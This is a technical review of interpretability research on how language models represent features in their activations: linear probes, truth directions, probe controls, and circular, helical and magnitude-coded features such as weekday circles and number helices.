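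Larger models gave better predictions. On the world map, the probe's R², the share of variance it explains on names it was not trained on, rose from 0.881 in the 7B model to 0.896 in the 13B and 0.911 in the 70B. It rose more for obscure material, from 0.564 to 0.746 for headlines and from 0.219 to 0.359 for New York City. Llama 2 models also did far better than Pythia models, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to training data (2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 and 300 billion for Pythia). This suggests that much of the improvement reflects how much the models have learned.

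A probe can reach a high R² even if the model doesn't represent where places are relative to each other. If the model had a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, the probe could learn each country's average latitude and longitude and predict that every place is near the middle of its country. The coordinates would then come from the probe's weights, not the model. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe and measured how well it located places in that country. For each place, their error measure is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5.

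When a country was left out of the probe's training data, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 for the 7B model and from 0.071 to 0.164 for the 70B model, so ten times as many parameters made almost no difference on this test. The probes put the left-out countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model itself represents space. The error rose much less for dates, from 0.115 to only 0.119 when the 70B model's probe predicted dates for historical figures from a century left out of its training data.

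### A shared direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the same three Llama 2 models to test whether one direction separates true from false statements on every topic. They wrote sets of simple statements about cities, translations and numbers, and analyzed the models' activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most.

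In the 7B model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions. In the 70B model, true statements separated from false ones along a common direction for both kinds of comparison.

A feature such as "the first number is bigger" would explain the 13B pattern, because it is present in true "larger than" statements and in false "smaller than" statements. The 70B pattern requires a feature closer to truth itself. Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models linearly represent more abstract features. On this account, the smaller models' features may be just as linear, and size changes which features dominate the activations. A similar progression occurred across the layers of the 13B model.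 Statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in a shared direction. Comparing two models at the wrong layers could therefore produce a difference that looks like an effect of size.

Probes also transferred better between topics in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. To check whether these probes were detecting likely text instead of true text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on text with no factual content that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token. Those probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, such as datasets of negated statements.

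The researchers then added the probes' directions to activations and measured how far the model's verdict moved, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model was as confident as it is on genuine examples. With directions from logistic regression trained on city statements, the effect of making false statements pass as true rose from 0.13 in the 13B model to 0.55 in the 70B. The effect of making true statements pass as false rose from 0.19 to 0.99. A simpler direction, the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, scored 0.77 and 0.90 on these two tests in the 13B model, and 0.58 and 0.89 in the 70B. The apparent gain from scale therefore depends heavily on how researchers find the direction.

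### Grammar and prediction in newer comparisons

Three models from one family are weak evidence for a trend. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested 25 models from five families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They used the same difference between averages, this time between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. They then tested the resulting direction on 67 datasets from a separate benchmark, each covering one grammatical pattern.

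A probe succeeded on a dataset if it did significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels and beat their average accuracy by at least 5%. Pythia-14m's probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets and Qwen3-14B's on 94.0%. Model size was the best predictor of the differences between models. In a second experiment, Li and Kim trained a probe on one grammatical pattern and tested it on the others. Size explained 59% of the variation in success between models when the probes used the activation at the end of the sentence. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest success rate there, at 94.4%, although it was not the largest model.

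Li and Kim also compared the probe's accuracy with that of the model's output probabilities, which helps to separate knowledge from linearity. The test used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, and counted a choice as correct if the grammatical sentence received the higher probe score or probability. In small models the probe was less accurate than the probabilities, by as much as 13.4 percentage points, so the models' outputs reflected grammatical distinctions that the linear probe couldn't recover. This deficit shrank as model size increased and eventually reversed, with the probe ahead by up to 6.9 points. The comparison is better evidence than a rising probe score alone that larger models make a feature more linearly accessible, though it extends only to 14 billion parameters.

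The choice of layer may account for part of this result. Li and Kim always read the final layer, and Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, found that late layers behave differently in small models. Xu tested whether distances between activations match what is needed to predict the next token, using seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families.

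For each layer, Xu tested whether distances between activations aligned better with the subspace the model uses to score possible next tokens than with random subspaces of equal size. At the best layers, the alignment was 9 to 24 standard deviations above the random level.

Models with activations of up to 1,024 dimensions gradually lost this alignment in their late layers during training, even as their predictions kept improving. Models with 2,048 dimensions or more kept it throughout. Xu traced the loss to a few dominant directions that had moved away from the subspace used for prediction. Removing them restored the alignment, so they had masked the structure in the small models without destroying it. Small models appear to face a trade-off that wider models avoid. Li and Kim's probes might therefore do better on small models if applied at an earlier layer or after the dominant directions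 are removed.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

These studies mostly used single sentences or short names. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction keeps its meaning over a longer exchange. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave it yes-or-no questions about basic facts, each followed by a right or wrong answer, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the answer token to tell right answers from wrong ones.

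Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few inverted answers. The probe's outputs flipped, so that wrong answers scored as factual. The probe's direction might have represented the expected answer all along, which is normally the factual one. They therefore retrained the probe on ordinary and opposite-day examples together, which required a direction that tracked the facts in both.

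That probe also reversed its classifications on some questions when the researchers replayed two conversations, one in which a model comes to claim consciousness and another in which it promotes chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe still classified general science questions correctly, but on questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective experiences), it scored the wrong answers as factual. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

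The effect was weaker but still clear in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little reliable change. In these experiments, the direction was therefore less dependable in the larger model, though Lampinen and colleagues caution that the 4B model may just be worse at processing long contexts. They also reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, but couldn't test that model further because it answered the consciousness questions at chance level even without a conversation.

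A reversal of this kind is a different failure from curvature. Let t be +1 for a factual answer and −1 for a false one, and let c be +1 before the conversation and −1 after it. A simple description of the probe's score s is

s = c · t

At any one moment c is fixed, so s is a perfectly linear readout of t. If we pool both situations in equal numbers, s is right half the time, no better than guessing.

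The circle of weekdays, by contrast, keeps the same shape across contexts, so a more flexible probe fitted to the same activations can learn that shape and read the day in every later context. Such a probe doesn't help with a reversal if all its training examples come from before the conversation, because c never changes in them. It helps only if the training data include examples from both before and after the reversal and the activation also contains c. The probe could then multiply the linear reading by c, and a researcher might mistake its advantage over a linear probe for a sign of curvature.

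The representation may have stayed linear, with only the label for the direction being wrong. The direction might represent what the character now speaking would assert, much as the Othello model tracked "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. When they scripted an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories that were clearly fictional had much less effect. But if the direction does represent truth and the context reverses its sign, then truth and context do not combine by addition, which is the most serious kind of breakdown. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

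Steering along a direction meant to push the model towards answering "yes" worked as intended with no prior conversation and after a conversation about consciousness, but had the opposite effect after a conversation about chakras. A similar risk is that an SAE could keep reconstructing activations accurately after researchers' labels for its latents had become wrong.

### More linear dimensions, but the same intrinsic dimension

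A probe tests one feature at a time. Other researchers have measured the shape of the whole set of activations, using two kinds of dimension. The linear dimension is the number of straight axes needed to capture nearly all the variation, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways activations vary locally. For example, a circle has a linear dimension of 2 and an intrinsic dimension of 1.

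Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured both in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, along with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They defined linear dimension as the number of principal components that account for 99% of the variance. To estimate intrinsic dimension, they took each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and computed the ratio μ of the second to the first. If points are spread evenly over a small region of intrinsic dimension I, then

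probability that the ratio is at most μ = 1 − μ^(−I)

In I dimensions, the median ratio of the distance to a point's second-nearest neighbour to the distance to its nearest is 2^(1/I). This is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten, so the two distances become more similar as the dimension increases.

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues found that linear dimension grew in proportion to the width of the activations, with a correlation above 0.99, and reached the thousands, while intrinsic dimension stayed around ten at every width. This held both for sentences they generated from templates and for ordinary text. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found intrinsic dimensions of the same order in five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and 4,096-dimensional activations. Intrinsic dimension peaked in intermediate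 layers. The peak was absent in untrained models and much lower when the researchers shuffled the words of the text, so it reflects something the models learned about language.

The widening difference between the two dimensions fits curved features and sparse linear ones equally well. Larger models might curve a low-dimensional surface of activations through more of the available space, but a purely linear code would give the same two numbers. Suppose a model has thousands of features, each with its own direction, and any one text activates ten of them at varying strengths. Texts with the same ten active features lie on a flat ten-dimensional piece of activation space, and the pieces together span thousands of dimensions.

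These comparisons also depend on when in training they are made. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked the effective rank of activations, which is roughly the number of directions that carry substantial variance. In OLMo models from 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion, effective rank fell sharply early in training, then rose, and then fell again. Two models of different sizes could therefore differ because they had reached different phases.

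### Linear against nonlinear probes

A more direct way to look for curvature is to train a second, more flexible probe on the same activations. The usual choice is a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes

W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

from the activation h. If the MLP clearly outperforms the linear probe on new data, then the activation contains information about the feature that no single direction captures. This comparison also allows for differences in knowledge between models, since both probes read the same model.

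Gurnee and Tegmark made the comparison at all three Llama 2 sizes, using an MLP with 256 hidden neurons. The following table gives the linear probe's R², with the MLP's advantage or disadvantage in brackets:

| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 (+0.016) | 0.896 (+0.020) | 0.911 (+0.015) |
| US places | 0.799 (+0.020) | 0.825 (−0.001) | 0.864 (+0.005) |
| New York City places | 0.219 (−0.015) | 0.237 (−0.007) | 0.359 (−0.047) |
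| Historical figures | 0.785 (−0.010) | 0.804 (+0.014) | 0.835 (+0.004) |
| Entertainment | 0.788 (−0.042) | 0.806 (+0.002) | 0.885 (−0.001) |
| Headlines | 0.564 (−0.097) | 0.645 (+0.011) | 0.746 (−0.007) |

The linear scores rise with size in every row, but the MLP's advantage does not. On the world map, the linear probe reached about 98% of the MLP's R² at each size. The larger models' representations contained more information about places and dates, and a linear probe could recover about the same share of it. Where the MLP's advantage is negative, the MLP generalized worse from the training examples than the linear probe did, which is not evidence of extra linearity.

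Such a small gap does not prove that the features lie on straight lines. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) re-examined Llama 2 7B with two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets. It looked for any smooth functions of the year that the activations represent linearly, not just the year itself. For the release dates of songs, films and books, these functions together traced out a curve, from which a linear probe could still predict the date. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts that linear probes will succeed on curved features, and Anthropic's researchers found a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

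A large gap is ambiguous too. The feature might follow a curve, or it might be a combination of several features that are each linear. The gap could also come from the interference that Garg and colleagues analysed, which makes linear probes fail before other probes. In all of these cases, the activation could still be additive.

The MLP may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's representation. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, represents spatial relations in a sentence. In an early layer, the MLP probe scored up to 0.214, well above the linear probe. But the same MLP scored 0.218 when it received only a list of the words in the sentence, without CLIP. Its early-layer score therefore doesn't show that CLIP had represented the spatial relations there, because the MLP did as well from the words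 alone.

Results from other models are mixed:

- *More than Correlation* (2023) found that nonlinear probes consistently beat linear ones at locating places from the activations of DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, two older models. This contradicts Gurnee and Tegmark's result, though on different models.
- *Activations as Features* (2025) found the opposite for grading essays with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes did consistently better.
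- *MedProb* (2026) found almost no difference on medical questions about images: 81.3% for the linear probe and 80.9% for the MLP in one model, and 81.4% and 81.6% in another.
- *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes were more accurate overall but led to the same conclusions about which models and layers represented direction.

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) is the most systematic recent comparison across features. It covers 17 features of long passages in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. It measures probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random passage with the feature above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agarwal classed a feature as nonlinear if the MLP probe's AUROC exceeded the linear probe's by at least 0.03. Six features met this threshold in Llama and Gemma: legal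 formality, frustration, sentiment in film reviews, toxicity, deference and frequent negation. Five of these also met it in Mistral, where the gap for film sentiment was 0.027.

The count is uncertain because Agarwal also lists legal formality and frequent negation among five difficult features on which the MLP did worse than the linear probe and both were close to chance. By the stated rule, a feature can't be in both groups for the same model. That leaves four clear cases, or three in Mistral, all of them social or emotional judgements on which the linear probes did moderately well, with an average AUROC between 0.70 and 0.90. Toxicity may well be a combination of simpler features, such as insults and their targets, in which case a gap would be unsurprising even in a fully additive representation. All three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the benchmark cannot show whether the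 gap changes with size.

The gap between linear and MLP probes may depend on how a model is used. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model began its answer, whether it would solve a problem. With ordinary generation, the MLP did little or no better than the linear probe. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was set to high reasoning, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.64 and the MLP's was 0.76. The study suggests that reasoning may preserve the signal in a nonlinear form. However, when the probes predicted the model's success rate rather than whether it would succeed, high reasoning lowered the MLP's performance more than the linear probe's. The signal may therefore have become weaker, or the outcome harder to predict, without a change in the representation's geometry.

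No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured this gap across several sizes of one model family, and no one seems to have published a measurement for any model above 70 billion parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 table is still the best evidence on how the gap changes with scale, but it covers only places and dates.

### What a wider activation gives a probe for free

Larger models usually have longer activation vectors, which help a linear probe even if the larger model has learned nothing more. One reason is that the probe can memorise its training examples. Agarwal's benchmark provides 1,400 training passages for each feature, and activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones, though testing it on new examples reveals the memorisation.

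The second reason still applies under such a test. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from a known result about random features. If a network computes enough random nonlinear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth quantity, and a linear probe only has to find the weights. In the paper's simulation, an input that depended on two hidden numbers was passed through an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, even on new examples.

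Language depends on far more than two quantities, so the simulation does not show that everything becomes readable at a width of 4,096. It does show that a probe's success can rise with width for reasons unrelated to training. Kutluozen and colleagues propose also running the prediction backwards, from the feature values z to the activation f:

reverse R² = 1 − (average of ‖f − Wz − μ‖²) / (average of ‖f − mean of f‖²)

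Reverse R² is the share of the activation's variance that the features explain linearly. At a width of 1,024, the linear probe scored perfectly on trained networks whether or not training penalised large weights. The reverse R² was 0.99 with the penalty, 0.78 without it, and about 0.2 for an untrained network. On six vision models, the tests gave results between those for a random network and those for a model built mainly around the probed features.

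The reverse test is stricter than the linear representation hypothesis. In a language model with thousands of features, each feature accounts for only a small share of the variance, even if every feature has its own perfect direction. Kutluozen and colleagues partly correct for this by dividing the score by the highest value that the activation's variance allows. A low score could also come from either a random network or a feature stored faithfully along a curve.

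*Learning to Read Out* (2026) used three simpler controls in a study of language models, covering Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and OLMo-2-7B. It compared each probe with one trained on an untrained version of the same model, one given only the prompt's tokens, and one given random numbers. The untrained model is the most useful control for size because it has the same width and layers. If probe scores rise with model size as fast on untrained models as on trained ones, the trend comes from the architecture.

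*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a lot is at stake for the user. The probes are not strictly linear, because they first weight the tokens by relevance. They scored 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B and only modestly less on Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier that used only word counts did much worse.

The following table lists the main controls and studies that ran them:

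| Control | What it tests | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Whether the probe would fit any labels | Li and Kim |
| Untrained model | Whether the architecture alone makes the feature readable | *Learning to Read Out* |
| Words without the model | Whether the input already gives the answer away | *Learning to Read Out*, *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* |
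| Position before the feature appears | Whether the probe finds a signal where none should exist | Li and Kim |
| Fewer dimensions | Whether the probe depends on a large number of weights | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| New topics or groups | Whether the direction generalises | Gurnee and Tegmark, Marks and Tegmark, Li and Kim |
| Probability of the text | Whether the probe detects likely text instead | Marks and Tegmark, Li and Kim |
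| Reverse prediction | How much of the activation the features explain | Kutluozen and colleagues, in vision models |
| Changed activations | Whether the direction affects the output | Marks and Tegmark |

Gurnee and Tegmark kept only the directions with the most variance, which left probes with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. The probes needed far fewer directions to recover the order of places and dates than to recover their exact values. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that the models represent space and time in their own coordinates, which the probe has to convert into degrees and years.

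Li and Kim trained probes on the token before each error, such as "dogs" in "These dogs likes to jump". These probes found no signal beyond noise in any of the 25 models, so greater width did not produce false detections. This does not rule out that random features help probes detect the error itself, because the token before it contains no information about the error. Li and Kim also trained probes on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones, and accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points.

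Even a probe that passes every other control shows only that the information is present. In Agarwal's benchmark, steering the model along the directions for features that linear probes detected well often had little effect on the text. Conversely, Marks and Tegmark found that a direction derived from likely and unlikely text detected truth poorly across their datasets, but adding it to the 13B model's activations was still fairly effective at making the model treat false statements as true, with a score of 0.70.

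## Experiments that found circular, helical and magnitude-coded features

A flexible probe's advantage over a linear one shows that no single direction fully captures a feature, but it doesn't show what shape the feature has. Some researchers have therefore proposed a specific shape, fitted it to a model's activations, and edited the activations to check whether the model uses it. They have found circles for days and months, a helix for numbers and, in small recurrent networks, a code in which the length of a token's vector gives the token's position. All of these findings contradict the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but only the length code breaks one of the two properties in Olah's definition of linearity.

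### Weekdays and months on circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, first needed a way to tell a true multi-dimensional feature from several simpler ones that occupy the same plane. They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to every input in some set, such as all mentions of a weekday. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

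- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- Mixture: the points fall into two groups that do not overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them. Dog breeds would be an example if each breed had its own axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition. Real activations rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. Their separability index is the lowest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information is the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero if they are independent. Their mixture index is

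largest value, over all v and c, of P(|v · f + c| < ε √(average of (v · f + c)²))

where f is the feature's vector and ε is 0.1. In two dimensions, this is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line.

An ideal circle of seven equally common weekdays is irreducible on both measures. However we rotate the axes, the two coordinates share at least 1.95 bits of information, out of the 2.81 bits needed to identify a day. A straight line can pass through at most two of the seven points, so the mixture index is 29%. If seven dog breeds each had their own axis, six would be at zero on any one axis, which gives a mixture index of at least 86%.

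Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for irreducible features. They reasoned that a large SAE would cover a circle with many latents pointing in similar directions, so they grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting points on both indices. In GPT-2 small, they had already spotted circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century by eye, and those groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. The months fell to 105th when the two scores were combined differently, so the ranking is better for drawing up a shortlist than for deciding which features are irreducible. The same method found circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

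A model might represent weekdays or months in a circle without using that circle to answer questions. To test this, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts that require modular arithmetic, such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give, even though its activations also contain the circles.

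The researchers then edited the activation at the day's token in the two larger models. They fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components to a unit circle, with day α at (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). To change Monday to Thursday, they set the position on the circle to Thursday's and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as effectively as inserting the whole activation from a prompt about Thursday. Editing the circle usually worked better than inserting the five leading components.

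Editing the circle that the SAE had found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B also raised the score of the new day's answer above that of the original answer, by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When Engels and colleagues applied both circles to layer 6, the SAE's circle gave a lead of 2.32, while the directly fitted circle left the two scores level. The SAE's plane was apparently more stable than that of the directly fitted circle.

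Two further results suggest that the circle is a single continuous feature. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points all over the plane, including well inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended on the angle. In layer 30, "very late on Tuesday" was shifted towards Wednesday and "very early on Tuesday" towards Monday. Olah had proposed looking for this kind of halfway case.

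Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features. Such features may be rare, many may need more than two dimensions, or the grouping method may miss them. The search therefore shows that they exist, but not what share of a model's features they make up.

### Numbers on a helix

Days and months repeat, so a circle can represent them well. The last digits of whole numbers also repeat, although the numbers themselves don't. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

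In GPT-J, the activations for successive numbers varied with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the leading principal component increased roughly in a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10, and modelled the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

where the matrix C places these nine quantities in activation space. A line combined with one circle makes an ordinary helix, and this version has four circles that share a line. On the circle with period 10, all numbers ending in 7 are at the same point. The line and the larger circle distinguish 37 from 47.

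They propose that the models add by rotating these circles, a method they call the Clock algorithm. For 37 + 25, the numbers are at 7/10 and 5/10 of a turn on the circle with period 10. Together they make 12/10 of a turn, which ends at the same point as 2/10, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with period 100, the turns add up to 62/100, which gives 62.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J adds two numbers in three steps. Attention heads, which copy information between tokens, first bring the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

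To test the helix, they ran the model on one sum and replaced the activation for its first number with a different number's. They measured how far this raised the score of the answer that matched the new number. The following table shows the effect at the best layer for the full activation, its nine leading principal components, the helix, and a polynomial with nine terms:

| Task | Full activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
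|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix has 86% of the full activation's effect for addition and 95% for subtraction. For multiplication by 1.5, it has only 66% and does worse than the principal components, so GPT-J's number activations must have some structure that the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order has no causal effect, so it is unlikely that the helix works only because its formula is flexible.

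The evidence for the algorithm is less complete than the evidence for the helical shape. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons are enough to answer 80% of the sums. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced those neurons' inputs with values from a formula based on the helices, the model kept roughly three quarters of its performance. They suspect the MLP layers use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b to turn two helices into a third, but they did not isolate that calculation in the model. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, possibly because its MLP layers have a different design. Nikankin and colleagues argue instead that models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in individual neurons.

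### Chemical elements on a spiral

The largest language model in this group of studies is Llama 3.1 70B, which Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, used to study the first 50 chemical elements. Elements have an atomic number, which rises steadily, and a group, or column of the periodic table, which recurs. Lei and Cooper tested whether the model combines the two in a spiral, with coordinates

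(cos θ, sin θ, r), where θ = 2π × group / 18 and r is the atomic number.

For each element, they used the other elements' activations to predict what its activation in layer 20 should be if the spiral were correct. They inserted the prediction into the model in place of the real activation and read off the atomic number that the model gave. They repeated this with other shapes:

| Shape | Answers within 2 of the true number | Correlation with the true number |
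|---|---|---|
| Straight line (atomic number only) | 38% | 0.96 |
| Grid of atomic number, group and row | 48% | 0.92 |
| Spiral | 70% | 0.88 |
| Spiral that widens with atomic number | 72% | 0.90 |
| Spiral with shuffled angles | 20% | 0.85 |
| Line with shuffled atomic numbers | 10% | 0.15 |

The spirals produced the most near misses and exact answers, and shuffling the angles removed the advantage. But the straight line gave the highest correlation, so which shape looks best depends on the measure. The line also has only one coordinate, while the spirals have three. When Lei and Cooper applied the widening spiral to prompts about the plain numbers 1 to 50, 48% of the answers were still within 2, so some of the spiral's success may come from how the model represents numbers in general. The study is decent evidence that a straight line is not enough in a 70-billion-parameter model, but weaker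 evidence for this particular spiral.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

In all of these shapes, a change in meaning changes the activation's direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks that encode information in the activation's length instead. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process one token at a time and must store all earlier input in a single state vector, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Networks of every size, from 48 to 1,024 dimensions, repeated at least 95% of the sequences perfectly.

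Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace. To test this, they swapped the contents of a subspace between two sequences and checked whether the network's output changed accordingly. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Neither edit worked in the smallest networks. There, the gates that control how much of each new token enters the state closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each token seemed to enter with a shorter vector than the one before. The researchers therefore tried a third edit, which subtracted one token's vector and added another's, both scaled to suit the position. The table shows how often each edit produced the intended sequence:

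| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Token vectors scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The scaled edit also works in large networks that have separate subspaces, so its success alone does not prove that a network stores position as length. The evidence that the smallest networks do this also depends on the other two edits failing there. Csordás and colleagues call this kind of storage an "onion" representation, because the network has to remove one layer to reach the next.

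Two tokens in a single dimension are enough to show how this works. Let A be +1 and B be −1, and let each position have 0.4 times the scale of the one before, the factor in the toy model that Csordás and colleagues built. A sequence of three tokens then has the state

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃

and the eight possible sequences lie on a line in this order:

| BBB | BBA | BAB | BAA | ABB | ABA | AAB | AAA |
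|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.56 | −1.24 | −0.76 | −0.44 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.56 |

Suppose the state is 0.76. It is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting A's contribution of 1 leaves −0.24, so the second token is B. Adding back 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is A. This works because the factor is below 0.5, so the later tokens together can never outweigh the current one.

A linear probe can read the first token from the sign of h, but not the second. Sequences with A in second place have the values −0.76, −0.44, 1.24 and 1.56, and those with B have values both below and between these. The best single threshold classifies six of the eight sequences correctly for the second token and five for the third. More dimensions wouldn't help if each token kept the same direction in every position, because "A in first place" and "A in second place" would still lie on one line.

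The formula for h is a sum, so the code satisfies the first of Olah's two properties, composition as addition. It violates the second, intensity as scaling, because scaling A's vector by 0.4 means that A is in second place, not that A is weaker. We could preserve the scaling property by treating "A in second place" as a separate feature that is either present or absent, but that feature would have no direction of its own and no fixed linear readout.

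Comparing a linear probe with an MLP probe would not have revealed this code. In networks with 64 dimensions, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences, an MLP probe 4%, and a probe designed to remove one layer at a time 97%. A small gap between the two standard probes can therefore mean that both have failed, though a researcher would see from their low scores that something was missing.

### Has anyone found such a code in a transformer?

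No one appears to have reported an onion code in a transformer language model. The only example in Lee and colleagues' survey is the one in GRUs. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined a related possibility in a transformer, that attention heads responding to the marker at the start of a text might record distance from it in the length of the vectors they write. The correlation between length and position was at most 0.31, and position instead followed a smooth two-dimensional curve along fixed axes. The test covered only a few heads and one kind of information, so it was far from a general search.

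Transformers may differ from the GRU, which can peel off layers because it receives each token it produces as its next input. When Csordás and colleagues removed that input, networks with 64 dimensions learned a code that a linear probe could read for 89% of sequences. A transformer also feeds its output back, but its attention heads can look up earlier tokens directly, so it has less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector. But Csordás and colleagues note that language models have to store an enormous number of features in a relatively small residual stream, which might favour similar compression. They suspect that onion codes can arise in transformers but did not test this.

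### Which claims the findings contradict

Engels and colleagues' paper originally challenged linear representation in general. Olah's note for Anthropic was partly a reply to it, and under his definition a circle still counts as linear if it adds and scales. Engels and colleagues now accept this. They describe their circles as linear in the sense that each occupies a small linear subspace, and nonlinear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. Their own revised hypothesis keeps the sum:

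activation = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is a low-dimensional feature and each matrix Vᵢ places it in its own nearly perpendicular subspace.

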